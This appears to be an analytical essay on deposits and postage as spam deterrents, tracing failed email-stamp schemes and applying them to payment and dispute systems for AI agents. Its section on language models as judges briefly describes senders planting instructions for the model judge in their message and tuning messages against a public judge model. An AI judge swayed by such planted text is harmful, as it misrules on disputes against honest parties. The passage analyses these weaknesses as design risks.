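| Vanquish | Five-cent deposit per message | Trial offered to 400 people | Never became widely used |
| Goodmail | Postage of 0.25 to 1 cent | AOL, Yahoo and four other large providers | Closed in 2011 |
| Outlook postmark | Proof of work | On by default in Outlook 2007 | Microsoft removed it in Outlook 2010 |
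| CentMail | One-cent donation | Working trial version | Yahoo had no plans to develop it |
| Attention bond | Deposit set by the recipient | None | Remained a proposal |

The two paid schemes that reached many mailboxes sold certification to established companies, which mostly emailed people who had agreed to hear from them. Neither tested whether a business would risk a few cents to email someone who didn't know it, or whether the recipient would return the money.

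### Levine's objections

John Levine argued for years that email payments couldn't work. His fullest statement about deposits is *Attention Bonds* (Levine, 2008). The post is dated 2008, but he probably wrote it in 2004, because he says in it that Vanquish's patent was issued "earlier this year", and the patent office granted that patent in February 2004.

One objection is that even a fake payment costs money to check. If a stamp is just a string of characters, a spammer can make one up or copy a real one. A digital signature exposes invented stamps, but to catch copies, the recipient's provider still has to ask the issuer whether each correctly signed stamp has already been used. Only honest senders' stamps bring in money to help pay for these checks.

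Levine (2005), in *How much money is there in e-postage?*, estimated how much an issuer of email stamps could spend on running the system. Of 100 billion emails a day, 80 billion are spam with no valid payment, and half of the rest come from known senders who don't need stamps. That leaves 10 billion one-cent stamps, worth $100 million a day. If providers take 90% of this for accepting the mail, the issuer is left with $10 million. Levine concluded that the issuer would have to process a valid stamp for 0.1 cents and reject a fake one for 0.01 cents.

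Those costs would add up to $18 million. If rejecting a fake costs a tenth as much as accepting a real stamp, the issuer needs about 0.056 cents per valid stamp to break even, before paying for fraud, lawyers or building the system. A deposit scheme would bring in even less, because most honest senders would get their deposits back.

The number of payments would also have far exceeded what any payment system of the time could handle. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day. Levine estimated that if only one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need to handle roughly a thousand times as many. At the same rate, Laurie and Clayton's estimate of 72 billion emails a day implies about 1,400 times PayPal's volume.

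Someone also has to move the money between providers. In *the e-postage argument* (Levine and Shein, 2004), an exchange on an anti-spam mailing list, Levine counted about 5,000 internet providers in the United States and at least as many elsewhere. If 10,000 providers settled with each other directly, they would need about 50 million accounts, one for each pair, and each provider would have to find out who hadn't paid and stop accepting their stamps. Barry Shein, who ran a provider, replied that a central service could collect everyone's figures and send each provider one bill, which would reduce the number of accounts to 10,000. Levine pointed out that banks already had such services, and they cost more per transaction than a stamp was likely to bring in.

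Deposits would also attract fake banks. To avoid depending on one company, several banks could issue bonds, and each could confirm its own. But Levine imagined a fake bank that would confirm every bond and never pay. The recipient's bank would therefore need a list of trustworthy banks. A central registry like Visa's could maintain the list, but it would then control the whole system. Without one, banks around the world would have to make agreements with one another.

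Criminals might profit by receiving messages too. They could trick people into writing to them and then keep the deposits. Secure identification would stop forgers from avoiding deposits by posing as friends, but a provider that can reliably identify senders can share records of who sends spam and block them. It doesn't then need billions of dollars' worth of payment systems. (Levine also objected that people in poor countries couldn't afford the deposits.)

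Shein thought Levine was criticizing the weakest possible design. Shein argued that the telephone network charged customers around the world despite fraud and unpaid bills, and that perhaps email providers didn't need to settle payments with each other. But Shein agreed that very small payments cost more to process than they were meant to cover, so neither thought one-cent stamps would work.

### Which explanation fits

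People who ran or observed these schemes give several other reasons for their failure. Goel and colleagues emphasise that senders won't buy stamps until recipients check for them, which recipients won't do while few senders buy them. In the BU Today interview, Van Alstyne proposed to solve this with an automatic reply to any stranger who wrote without a bond. The reply would offer to deliver the message if the sender installed software, which would also open an account where advertisers could pay the sender. Van Alstyne expected this to spread quickly once large providers joined, but conceded that it needed a critical mass.

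This explains Vanquish fairly well, but not Bonded Sender, which had more than 200 million mailboxes when Return Path dropped the bond, or Goodmail, which had AOL as a partner from the start. It also doesn't fully explain the Outlook postmark, because Microsoft could turn on postmarking of outgoing mail for every user of the new version.

Mailing lists were as inconvenient for stamps as for puzzles, but they were probably not a decisive obstacle. Goel and colleagues recommended that subscribers exempt the lists they had joined, and deposits that apply only to first contacts allow the same exemption.

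Filters are a better explanation for Goodmail's failure. Suppose certification saves one message in five from the junk folder. At a quarter of a cent per message, it is worth buying only if a delivered message is worth more than 1.25 cents. If filters improve so that certification saves only one message in a hundred, a delivered message has to be worth more than 25 cents. Bonded Sender's licence cost about 0.003 cents per message for a company sending five million a month, so it would still be worth buying in that case if a delivered message were worth more than about a third of a cent.

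It is less certain how well the filters worked. Word to the Wise thought in 2011 that nearly all good senders reached the inbox, but it had earlier reported a Return Path study in which a fifth of the email that people had agreed to receive never got there. Return Path had a commercial interest in this finding because it sold a product to the senders of such email. Even if the study was right, many companies may have found it cheaper to improve their mailing practices than to pay for every message.

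Providers also risked losing users if they charged for email, since people were used to getting it free and could switch to a provider that didn't charge. The EFF worried that providers would come to like the revenue from certified mail, but Yahoo gave up that revenue to regain control of its users' inboxes. If unwanted certified mail drove users away, a fraction of a cent per message would do little to make up for the loss.

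The certification schemes probably lost to filters and to cheaper ways of checking senders. Deposits between strangers hardly reached the market. Someone would have had to build an expensive payment system before anyone could benefit, and the companies best placed to build it already had filters good enough to keep their users.

### Payment inside a web request

Much of the payment system that Levine said would have to be built now exists, because agents need to pay for data and services. *Who told the agent it could spend?* (Canton, 2026) proposes a way to charge for tools that agents find through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The method uses x402, the protocol that lets a service answer a request with a price.

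An office could use the same method to charge for delivering a message. Its agent would offer strangers a tool for sending messages, and a gateway in front of the tool would charge five cents for each one. The caterer's wallet would approve the payment if it met the owner's spending rules, and the gateway would then pass the message on.

The five-cent charge is postage, and it would become a deposit only if the office refunded it for acceptable messages. In Canton's design, the gateway collects the money before it forwards the request, so a refund would be a second payment. *A Server-Side Model for Gating Agent-Initiated Human-Sourced Asynchronous HTTP Tasks* (Choo, 2026) describes a more flexible arrangement for agents that pay for human work. A server can reserve part of a customer's existing balance, and the model includes a stage for credits and refunds. A message service could use a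 similar reservation as a deposit.

Choo's model also makes copied payments easier to catch. The server creates a random number for each payment it requests and accepts that number only once, so it can reject a proof of payment reused for another message by checking its own records. With email stamps, the recipient's provider would have had to ask the issuer whether a stamp had already been used. To confirm that a new payment is real, the server still needs an outside check or must look at the blockchain, the shared public record on which many of these payments take place.

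A fake bank is also less of a threat. Zhang and colleagues describe services that wait for the blockchain to record a transfer before they do any work. A recipient that does this doesn't have to trust an unknown bank's promise to pay, because the money has already arrived. The recipient also specifies which currency it will accept. Because the money can go straight from one wallet to another, thousands of internet providers don't have to settle accounts every month.

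Standards are at an early stage. Choo's draft, from July 2026, lists these:

- x402 began at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. A foundation under the Linux Foundation took it over and began operating in July 2026.
- The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo Labs, dates from March 2026. It builds on a proposed "Payment" scheme for web requests, which no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, had adopted by July.
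- Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records what an owner has authorised an agent to buy, was still at version 0.2.

Competing standards would make deposits harder to use, because an agent that can pay through one system may not be able to pay through another. But this is a much smaller problem than email senders had, when most of them had no automatic way to pay.

### What a payment can cost

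Building the system doesn't resolve Levine's objection about cost per transaction. Zhang and colleagues still list fees and delays among the practical limits of blockchain payments. They consider card networks a poor fit for frequent small payments because the network must authorise each one separately.

The sender's rule shows how low the fees must be. If posting a deposit and returning it each cost a fee f, and the sender pays both, the sender writes only if

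g > 2f + (p + k)D

The choir gains half a cent from each concert announcement and loses a five-cent deposit 3% of the time, or 0.15 cents on average. If the holding cost is close to zero, that leaves 0.35 cents to cover two payments, so each must cost less than 0.175 cents. The caterer, who gains 50 cents, could afford almost 25 cents for each. A fee of one cent per payment would barely affect the caterer, but the choir would stop sending announcements even if readers returned every deposit. Like postage, the fee would deter senders who gain little from each message, even when readers welcome their messages, which is the problem deposits were supposed to solve.

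It is cheaper to record most deposits without moving any money. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which two parties exchange signed updates to a running account and settle the total later. If the choir sends 1,000 messages and loses 30 deposits, it owes $1.50. Paying this in a single transfer with a 30-cent fee would add only 0.03 cents per message.

However, the 30 deposits may belong to 30 different readers. To avoid 30 separate transfers, a service has to keep accounts for the readers too and pay them once they have accumulated enough. Someone has to hold the money, keep accurate records and deal with other services whose customers want to exchange messages. This is much like the central service that Shein proposed in 2004. If a few companies host most personal agents, they could settle with each other fairly easily, since ten companies form only 45 pairs. They could also decide,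 as Yahoo did, that they would rather control what reaches their users.

### Signed identities

Levine's argument about identity is harder to answer, because email developed largely along those lines. By 2009 a mail system could sign its messages to prove which domain had sent them, and a domain could publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail. Goel and colleagues noted that support for signatures was still incomplete. But neither method required payment, and a filter that can identify a sender can keep a record of that sender's behavior.

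Agents are getting similar credentials. Zhang and colleagues describe Skyfire, whose "Know Your Agent" system connects an agent's identity to the services it offers and uses. Other designs add information about an agent's past behaviour or the money it has staked. Where agents must identify themselves, a recipient can refuse those with bad records and doesn't need deposits from those with good ones.

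That leaves senders with no record anywhere, who may be honest newcomers or spammers using a new name. A signature shows that two messages came from the same agent, but not whether the first is worth reading. Screening these senders is the most plausible remaining use for a deposit, though it is narrower than the inventors intended, since they wanted every stranger to post one. A newcomer could stop posting deposits once enough recipients had vouched for it, if recipients shared their records.

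### New difficulties with agents

Agents may make it easier for criminals to collect deposits as recipients. With email, a criminal would have had to trick people into writing to a stranger, but agents look for new contacts by themselves. Suppose a swindler lists a fake office that wants catering, and 100,000 agents each send it an offer with a five-cent deposit. The swindler can keep $5,000 without reading the offers. Each agent's owner loses five cents and may never notice. Requiring payment to arrive before the message protects the reader from fake banks, but the sender then has to trust a stranger to return the money.

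Payments can also reveal who is writing to whom. On a forum run by XMTP, a messaging network for people with cryptocurrency wallets, one participant objected that paying for messages from an account exposes who is communicating. Email providers could have kept their customers' deposits hidden from the public, but payments on an open blockchain may be visible to anyone.

An office that asks for deposits may lose messages it wants. The caterer's agent may have no wallet, or its owner may have forbidden payments to strangers, and it can easily write to another office instead. In one respect, agents make it easier to be the first office to ask for deposits, because an agent with a wallet can respond to a request for payment in seconds, whereas Van Alstyne's automatic reply would have asked a person to install software and open an account.

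But an agent can avoid the request by sending an ordinary email. The sales pitches from iLands arrived this way, and so do the messages that personal agents send from their owners' email accounts. Email doesn't let recipients name a price before accepting a message. An office could send every stranger a link to a payment page, but it would then face nearly all the difficulties that Vanquish did. The new payment systems help only if strangers have to use a channel that supports those systems.

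None of the main systems Choo describes was designed to make strangers post a deposit. x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol handle payment for a service, Google's protocol records permission to spend, and MCP helps agents find and use tools. A developer could combine them to charge for messages but would have to add rules for refunds.

XMTP has considered charging strangers more directly. Its *Spam in the Permissionless Network*, which discusses ideas rather than the working network, suggests a fee that rises when many people write to the same inbox. According to the document, fees would make mass phishing less profitable but probably would not stop carefully targeted fraud. It also suggests that professional senders stake money to show that they are serious.

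The post also proposes a refundable "reputation fee", which works in the opposite way to a deposit. The network would hold the sender's money for up to 30 days. It would return all of the money if the recipient ignored the invitation to talk, and destroy it if the recipient accepted. A junk sender whom everyone ignored would lose only the use of the money while it was held, but a caterer whose message was welcome would lose the whole fee. So would a swindler who persuaded the recipient to reply, whom an ordinary deposit would probably not penalize. XMTP says the idea needs more work to establish whether it creates the right incentives.

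## Who decides that a deposit is lost

Payment systems for agents can hold a deposit and return it, but someone has to decide whether the sender gets it back. A deposit separates wanted from unwanted senders only if the unwanted ones lose it more often. If the adjudicator keeps every deposit, it becomes a fee that all senders pay, and sending is almost free if every deposit is returned.

The decision could fall to the recipient, the platform that carries the message, an outside reviewer or an automatic rule:

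| Adjudicator | Information available | Gain from a forfeiture | Cost of a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The message and what it was worth to them | The whole deposit, under an attention bond | Almost nothing once they have read the message |
| Platform | Traffic from many senders, but not each recipient's tastes | The deposit or nothing, depending on the rules | Low for software, high for staff |
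| Outside reviewer or panel | Whatever the two sides submit | Usually a fee | Cents for a language model, dollars for a person |
| Automatic rule | Only what software can check, such as the number of messages | None | Close to nothing |

### Recipients who profit from saying no

The recipient is well placed to decide whether a deposit is lost, but under an attention bond has a financial reason to decide unfairly. The office manager has already read the caterer's offer and knows whether the office has a canteen. The manager also earns money by calling a welcome offer junk.

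Loder and colleagues explain why a caterer who loses a deposit often can't credibly threaten to stop writing. Suppose the manager keeps a 50-cent deposit, then adds the caterer to the list of people who can write for free. If each weekly order brings the caterer $20, the caterer will keep taking orders despite losing the 50 cents, so the manager gets both the lunches and the deposit. If every recipient does this, all senders face a 100% forfeiture rate, and those with little to gain, such as the choir, stop writing.

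Recipients may also attract mail just to collect the deposits, like the chess player who poses as a wine lover or the swindler with a fake office. Loder and colleagues add that people who wouldn't otherwise use email may join for the income. Senders tolerate some of this as long as sending mail still benefits them overall.

How many fake recipients a sender will tolerate depends on how much it gains from reaching a genuine one. Suppose the deposit is five cents, genuine recipients keep 3% of deposits, and fake ones keep them all. The caterer, who gains 50 cents from a message to a genuine office, makes money if up to 91% of the offices are fake. The choir, which gains half a cent, loses money once more than 6.5% of the addresses are fake. An agent can set up another fake office for almost nothing, and someone who runs a few of them has little reason to care how many there are in total. The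 number of fakes could therefore keep growing well past the point where the choir stops sending.

### Four reasons to give the money back

Loder and colleagues offer four reasons why recipients might return deposits anyway. Their reasons were meant for people, and not all of them apply as strongly to agents that their owners can copy.

A refund can show the sender that they have found the right person. A wine merchant can't tell wine lovers from chess players posing as wine lovers. Returning the 50-cent deposit sets a wine lover apart, because a chess player wants only the money. Refunds work for agents too, unless the impostor has something else to gain. A fake office that hopes to get $200 worth of food on credit will gladly return 50 cents to a caterer. A human swindler would then have to spend time keeping up the pretence, but copies of an agent can do that with hundreds of caterers at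 once. An honest office can show its interest more convincingly by ordering lunch.

Recipients may also want a reputation for returning deposits, since it attracts cautious senders. This is profitable only if their decisions are public and the extra messages are worth more than the deposits they give up. If a typical offer is worth five cents to a recipient, keeping a 50-cent deposit leaves it worse off only if doing so puts off more than ten later offers. Agents can look up a recipient's record before every message, which few people would bother to do. But the record is hard to interpret, because a recipient that keeps 60% of deposits may be greedy or may just get a lot of junk. And if an agent gets a bad record, its owner can replace it with a copy under a new name, so the record has to be tied to the owner.

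Of these reasons, copying weakens competition the most. Senders who have time to write to only some recipients will choose those who ask for smaller deposits. A caterer who writes every letter personally may have to choose, but the caterer's agent can write to every office in the city. An office then loses the offer only if it asks for more than the caterer will risk. Money may still limit the agent. With $20, it can have at most 400 five-cent deposits outstanding, so it should prefer offices that return them quickly.

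The last reason is that people who write to each other regularly take turns being the sender. Each could demand a deposit from the other, but handling deposits costs them both something, so they are better off exempting each other. Agents save less by doing this if they can post and return deposits for a tiny fraction of a cent. But an agent can keep a perfect record of who kept its deposits, and keep theirs in return. This works only if the agent's later copies have the record and the other side keeps the same identity.

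These reasons may well be enough to restrain an established office that wants to keep receiving offers, but they do little to restrain a fake office that disappears within days.

### Paying the money to someone else

One remedy is to let the recipient decide whether a deposit is lost but pay forfeited deposits to someone else. The manager then earns nothing by calling a good offer junk, and fake offices have no income. Loder and colleagues suggest paying a charity, a government or the other users. Bonded Sender similarly sent its fines to a foundation. Loder and colleagues caution that their theoretical argument for this arrangement fails if recipients can also filter out messages they don't want, or if a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the reader.

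The recipient also loses the compensation that could make a bond better than a perfect filter. A flat reading fee, which the sender pays whatever the ruling, could restore some of it without giving the recipient a reason to favor either ruling. But a fee of one cent would be twice what the choir earns from a message.

Redirecting the money doesn't stop recipients from taking deposits out of spite. A rival caterer could pose as a dozen offices, wait for offers and have every deposit sent to charity. Charging recipients a cent for each deposit they take would discourage this, but also honest complaints.

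Giving recipients none of the forfeited deposit also makes them cheaper to bribe. Suppose a junk sender posts a 50-cent deposit and offers the recipient ten cents to return it, which an AI agent can do by adding a line of text. A recipient who gets nothing from a forfeiture has a reason to accept, which cuts the sender's cost from 50 cents to ten. Under an attention bond, the offer would fail because the recipient could keep all 50 cents. Paying recipients may make them too strict, but it also makes them harder to bribe.

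Finally, recipients with nothing to gain may not bother to rule. The estimate that only one spam message in 1,000 drew a complaint describes readers who earned nothing by complaining. If deposits are returned when the recipient doesn't rule, junk senders will hardly ever lose theirs, but if they are forfeited, the choir will lose its deposit almost as often as a junk sender does. An agent that has just read a message can add a ruling for a few more tokens, so agents should fail to rule less often than people did. But an owner who gains nothing from accurate rulings has little reason to pay for careful ones.

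### The platform as judge

A platform can detect patterns that a single recipient can't, such as the same text going to 10,000 addresses. Bonded Sender used this advantage by fining companies that drew too many complaints, so it didn't need to establish whether any particular complaint was fair. However, a platform usually can't tell whether a particular recipient wanted what a message offered, such as lunch for an office.

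A platform that keeps forfeited deposits has the same incentive as a recipient, and many more deposits to take. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way to avoid this for companies that sell anonymous access to language models. Each customer puts up two stakes. Anyone can claim the first by proving mathematically that the customer tried to spend the same credit twice. The second covers breaches of the company's policies, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. The company decides whether a customer has breached its policies, but it can only have the second stake destroyed, not keep it.

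The same division would make sense for messages. The scheme could reward people for reporting violations that anyone can check, and destroy the deposit when the violation is a matter of opinion. Crapis and Buterin would also publicly record each destroyed stake, along with any evidence the company gives, so that outsiders could see how often the company punishes customers.

The customer still has no way to appeal. One reply to the proposal points out that an anonymous customer can't dispute the company's account of what a request cost without giving up their anonymity. An anonymous sender would have the same difficulty contesting a ruling on a message. Destroying the money also doesn't prevent favouritism, since a platform may be lenient with senders who bring it other business.

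### A rule that counts messages

The first of those two stakes relies on a rate-limiting nullifier, a cryptographic method that punishes members for sending too much without anyone having to judge them. Suppose the quota is 20 messages a day. The steps, as curryrasul explained in *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* (2023), are roughly these:

1. To join, a member chooses a secret number, pays a stake and publishes a hash of the secret, which identifies it without revealing it. The hash goes on a public list of members.
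2. The member numbers each day's messages from 0 to 19. For each message number, the member's software uses the secret and the date to calculate the slope of a line on a graph. The line crosses the vertical axis at the secret number.
3. Each message comes with one point on its line, and the text of the message determines which point. It also comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the sender is on the list, that the point is correct and that the message number is within the quota.
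4. To send a 21st message, the member has to reuse a number, which reveals a second point on the same line. Each message also carries a tag calculated from the slope, called the nullifier. Two messages with the same nullifier expose the reuse.
5. Anyone who has both points can work out the line and the secret. They can then use the secret to remove the member from the list and take the stake.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 3. The first message reveals the point (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't reveal the secret on its own. If a second message reveals (5, 22), the slope must be (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and the secret is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real system does the same calculation using remainders after division by a huge prime number.

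The rule depends only on the number of messages, so nobody has to read them, but it can't filter for quality. A swindler who sends 20 carefully targeted false invoices a day never loses the stake, while the choir loses it by announcing a concert to 1,000 people in one evening, even if all of them are pleased to hear about it. Quotas can vary between members. Status, which uses the method on its blockchain network, allows new users six free transactions a day and accounts with the best reputations more than 432,000.

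The stake may also be a weaker deterrent than it looks. *Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN) Review*, a 2023 audit by 0xKitetsu, 0xnagu and colleagues, notes that offenders can use a second identity to claim their own stake, so they lose only the fees. The developers acknowledged this. Destroying part of the stake would be one way to prevent it, but this would reduce the reward for catching offenders.

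The auditors also noted that exceeding the quota by 1,000 messages costs no more than exceeding it by one. If a spammer with a $10 stake could get 10,000 messages through before anyone reacted, each would cost 0.1 cents. The developers replied that other computers on the network can act as soon as they see the first violation.

*Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) describes a version of the method in which several parties share one stake and one quota, and can send a message only if all of them take part. An owner could use it to require several agents to agree before any of them writes to a stranger, which might stop an attacker who has taken over only one agent.

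### Votes by token holders

A panel of people, unlike a quota, can consider whether a message was any good. Kleros, a dispute service built on the Ethereum blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and a share of the stakes lost by jurors who don't. The losing side can appeal to a larger panel but must pay for the extra jurors.

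UMA, another blockchain service, settles bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), others then have between two hours and two days to challenge the answer, and it stands if nobody does. UMA settles most questions this way. On Polymarket, a first challenge usually restarts the process with a new proposal. If someone challenges that too, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit part of their stake.

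Nearly all cases settle by default. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or about 1%. After a second challenge, the typical question took another 2.8 to 3.7 days to settle, depending on the software version. That delay wouldn't be serious for a message deposit, since at 12% annual interest, holding a deposit for four more days costs about 0.13% of its value. The expense of a challenge is a bigger obstacle, because Polymarket requires a $750 bond, according to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*.

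A default can also let mistakes through. In July 2025 a baseball market paid out on the wrong team, and CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute following Zelensky* reports that UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a challenge. People had bet money on that result, and someone who has lost a few cents on a message has much less reason to check.

The votes have been contentious. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The voters decided this was not a suit, and many traders were furious.

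A later dispute was over whether a sale made before a deadline counted if it was disclosed afterwards. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Mwenda (2026) reports that 98.6% of the vote went to "No".

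Such a large majority doesn't prove that the answer was right. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that voters do best by matching the majority, which usually, but not always, means telling the truth. If a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, others may follow to avoid a penalty. The five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes at the time. In March 2025, one large holder influenced a ruling on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. According to a news report cited in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), Polymarket called this an unprecedented "governance attack".

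Voters may have money at stake as well. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial interest in the result. Few people would buy votes to win a single message deposit, but a company that sends millions of messages might, since one favourable precedent on what counts as acceptable could save it a lot of money.

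### One evaluator for each job

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard for agents that hire other agents, takes a simpler approach. A client locks up the payment, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start decides whether the provider gets the money. If the evaluator doesn't decide before a deadline, the client can take the payment back. The evaluator may be the client, another person or a program, and neither side can appeal the decision.

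This arrangement could hold a message deposit with few changes. The sender would be the client and lock up the deposit. The recipient would be the provider and receive the money if the evaluator ruled against the sender. If the recipient were also the evaluator, the deposit would work very much like an attention bond. The sender would get it back if the recipient did nothing.

The evaluator's pay would then need to change. In the standard's sample code, the evaluator earns a fee only when the provider gets paid, which gives it a reason to approve poor work on jobs. Under the same rule for messages, the evaluator would earn money only by taking the sender's deposit. The standard allows add-on programs that could pay the evaluator regardless of its decision.

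The size of the fee is a problem too. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant pointed out that a 0.5% fee on a $1 job gives the evaluator almost nothing. The developers of one test version switched to a fixed fee to deal with small jobs. The fee can't exceed the value of the job, and the evaluator gets 80% of the fee. If the developers set the fee at $5, a 50-cent deposit would go entirely to fees, with 40 cents for the evaluator and nothing for the recipient.

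Someone also has to choose the evaluator. The sender and recipient would each prefer one who favors them, and an evaluator who wants repeat business will try to please whoever chooses them. One suggestion in the *ERC-8183* discussion is to assign evaluators partly at random from a pool and require each to put up a stake, which they lose if they judge badly. But someone then has to decide when an evaluator has judged badly. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* (2026) describes another option, accepting only evaluators who have proved that they are human. That prevents an owner from filling the pool with copies of one agent, but it makes each ruling more expensive.

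### When a review costs more than the deposit

Levine argued that tribunals for email payments might be as expensive and unpleasant as spam. Suppose an office wrongly keeps the caterer's 50-cent deposit, and a human review costs $5. If the caterer has to pay for the review whatever the result, even a successful appeal would leave the caterer $4.50 worse off than not appealing.

Making the loser pay for the appeal helps only a little. The caterer then gains 50 cents by winning and loses $5 by losing, so an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is more than 91%. An office that knows this can keep almost any deposit if it has some excuse. For a caterer who is 80% sure of winning, an appeal is worthwhile only if the deposit is more than $1.25 when the loser pays, or more than $6.25 when the caterer always pays.

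Agents mostly deal in amounts too small to justify such reviews. Sanchez and Koh (2026) report in *AI Agents and the Next Wave of Onchain Demand* that payments through x402 averaged 83 cents over a month in early 2026. A $5 review would cost six times the average payment.

Combining cases can make a review affordable. If one office has kept 200 deposits of 50 cents each, $100 is at stake, and a reviewer could examine ten of the rulings for $50. This would work against a greedy office that gets a lot of mail, but not against a swindler who spreads the 200 deposits across 200 fake offices.

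Random checks are cheaper still. Suppose a platform reviews a random 1% of rulings against senders. The reviews cost an average of five cents per forfeited deposit, which the platform could deduct from the deposit. An office that wrongly keeps 50 cents has a 1% chance of facing a review, so the penalty has to be more than $50 to make cheating unprofitable, even if reviewers never make mistakes. The office would have to put up that money in advance, or a fake office could disappear without paying. Recipients would then be posting a deposit a hundred times larger than the senders', and many would probably not bother.

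### Language models as judges

A language model could review a dispute for 2.6 cents if it read 2,000 tokens at $10 per million and wrote 200 at $30 per million. If the loser pays for the review, the caterer should appeal over 50 cents whenever the chance of winning is more than about 5%. Senders might then appeal nearly every decision against them, though each appeal they lost would cost them 2.6 cents.

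The most relevant evidence on accuracy comes from Polymarket. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputes that UMA had settled. They told the models to search for information available before the vote and to apply Polymarket's rules. They asked each model three times and used the majority answer:

| Model | Agreed with UMA's decision | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
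| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71% | 86% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. But the scores measure agreement with UMA, and its voters can be wrong, as the disputes about the suit and the bitcoin sale show, so a model that repeated their mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

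Asking the same model several times provides little independent check on its answer. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA in 28 cases, and in at least 18 of those it gave the same answer all three times. If those repeated answers were mistakes, a panel of copies of Qwen Max would have made them unanimously. A panel of different models should do better, provided they don't share the same weaknesses.

Polymarket's questions usually concern public events, so the models could look for news reports that neither side had written. Such reports would rarely exist for a dispute over a message, such as whether an office would have welcomed a catering offer. The model would have to rely on the message itself and on what the two sides told it, and each side has a reason to slant its account. It might recognise a fraud or an obviously careless mass mailing, but it could only guess about matters of taste.

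Wen and colleagues also didn't test whether one side could talk a model into a favourable ruling, or whether the models tended to rule for long or fluent arguments. That matters more for messages because the main evidence is the sender's own text, which can contain instructions aimed at the judge. The email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst settings, which shows how badly a model can go wrong when it has to read an attacker's text, though a judge with more careful instructions should be harder to fool.

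If the judge is a publicly available model, a sender can also run a copy of it, test 100 versions of a message and send the one that gets the best ruling. At 2.6 cents each, the tests cost $2.60, and the sender can reuse the winning text thousands of times. A human panel is harder to test against because the sender can't copy its members. Keeping the judge's instructions secret or choosing at random among several models would make testing less useful, but would also make rulings harder for honest senders to predict.

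Models could handle the first appeal and leave the hardest cases to people, much as UMA settles most questions by default and puts the rest to a vote. Suppose recipients keep 5% of deposits, senders appeal a fifth of those decisions, and one appeal in 20 goes to a $5 human review. The model reviews would then cost about 0.03 cents per message sent, and the human reviews 0.25 cents. These costs would hardly affect the caterer, but the human reviews alone would take half of what the choir earns.

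## Manipulation that the recipient notices late or never

An adjudicator can rule on a message only if somebody complains about it. Recipients can complain about junk as soon as they read it, but they may not notice manipulation until weeks later, when the sender already has the deposit back, and some never notice it.

### Three conditions for a forfeiture

Take the hardest case first, a message that every recipient believes. The sender loses the deposit only if the victim notices the harm, does so while someone still holds the money, and convinces the adjudicator that the message broke the rules. The forfeiture rate is therefore a product of three probabilities:

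p = (noticed) × (noticed in time) × (ruled a violation)

Suppose half of the victims notice, 40% of those notice in time, and the adjudicator rules for 80% of the victims who complain in time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. A manipulator who gains $8 per message will accept any deposit below $50, but the caterer stops writing when the deposit reaches about $16.70, so no deposit can deter the manipulator and keep the caterer.

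A better adjudicator would make little difference here. If every complaint succeeded, the manipulator would still be willing to post a deposit of up to $40. The limit would be $25 if every victim noticed eventually, but no sooner than before, and $20 if everyone who ever noticed did so in time.

Whether victims notice manipulation depends on what they lose. An owner whose agent sends money to a swindler will probably see it on a bank statement, but one whose agent pays 10% too much for lunch may have nothing to compare the price with. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers describes a test marketplace set up by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Some models negotiated better than others, and the newsletter suggests that people with weaker agents won't notice they are doing worse.

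### Holding the money for longer

A longer holding period gives victims more time to complain, but honest senders have to wait for their money too. Suppose that 40% of the victims who will ever notice do so in the first month, and that 40% of the remainder do so in each later month. With a holding cost of 1% a month, the limits are as follows:

| Deposit held for | Share who notice in time | Deposit that stops the manipulator | Most the caterer will risk |
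|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | $47 | $12.50 |
| 2 months | 64% | $29 | $10.00 |
| 3 months | 78% | $23 | $8.33 |
| 6 months | 95% | $18 | $5.56 |
| 12 months | 99.8% | $15 | $3.33 |

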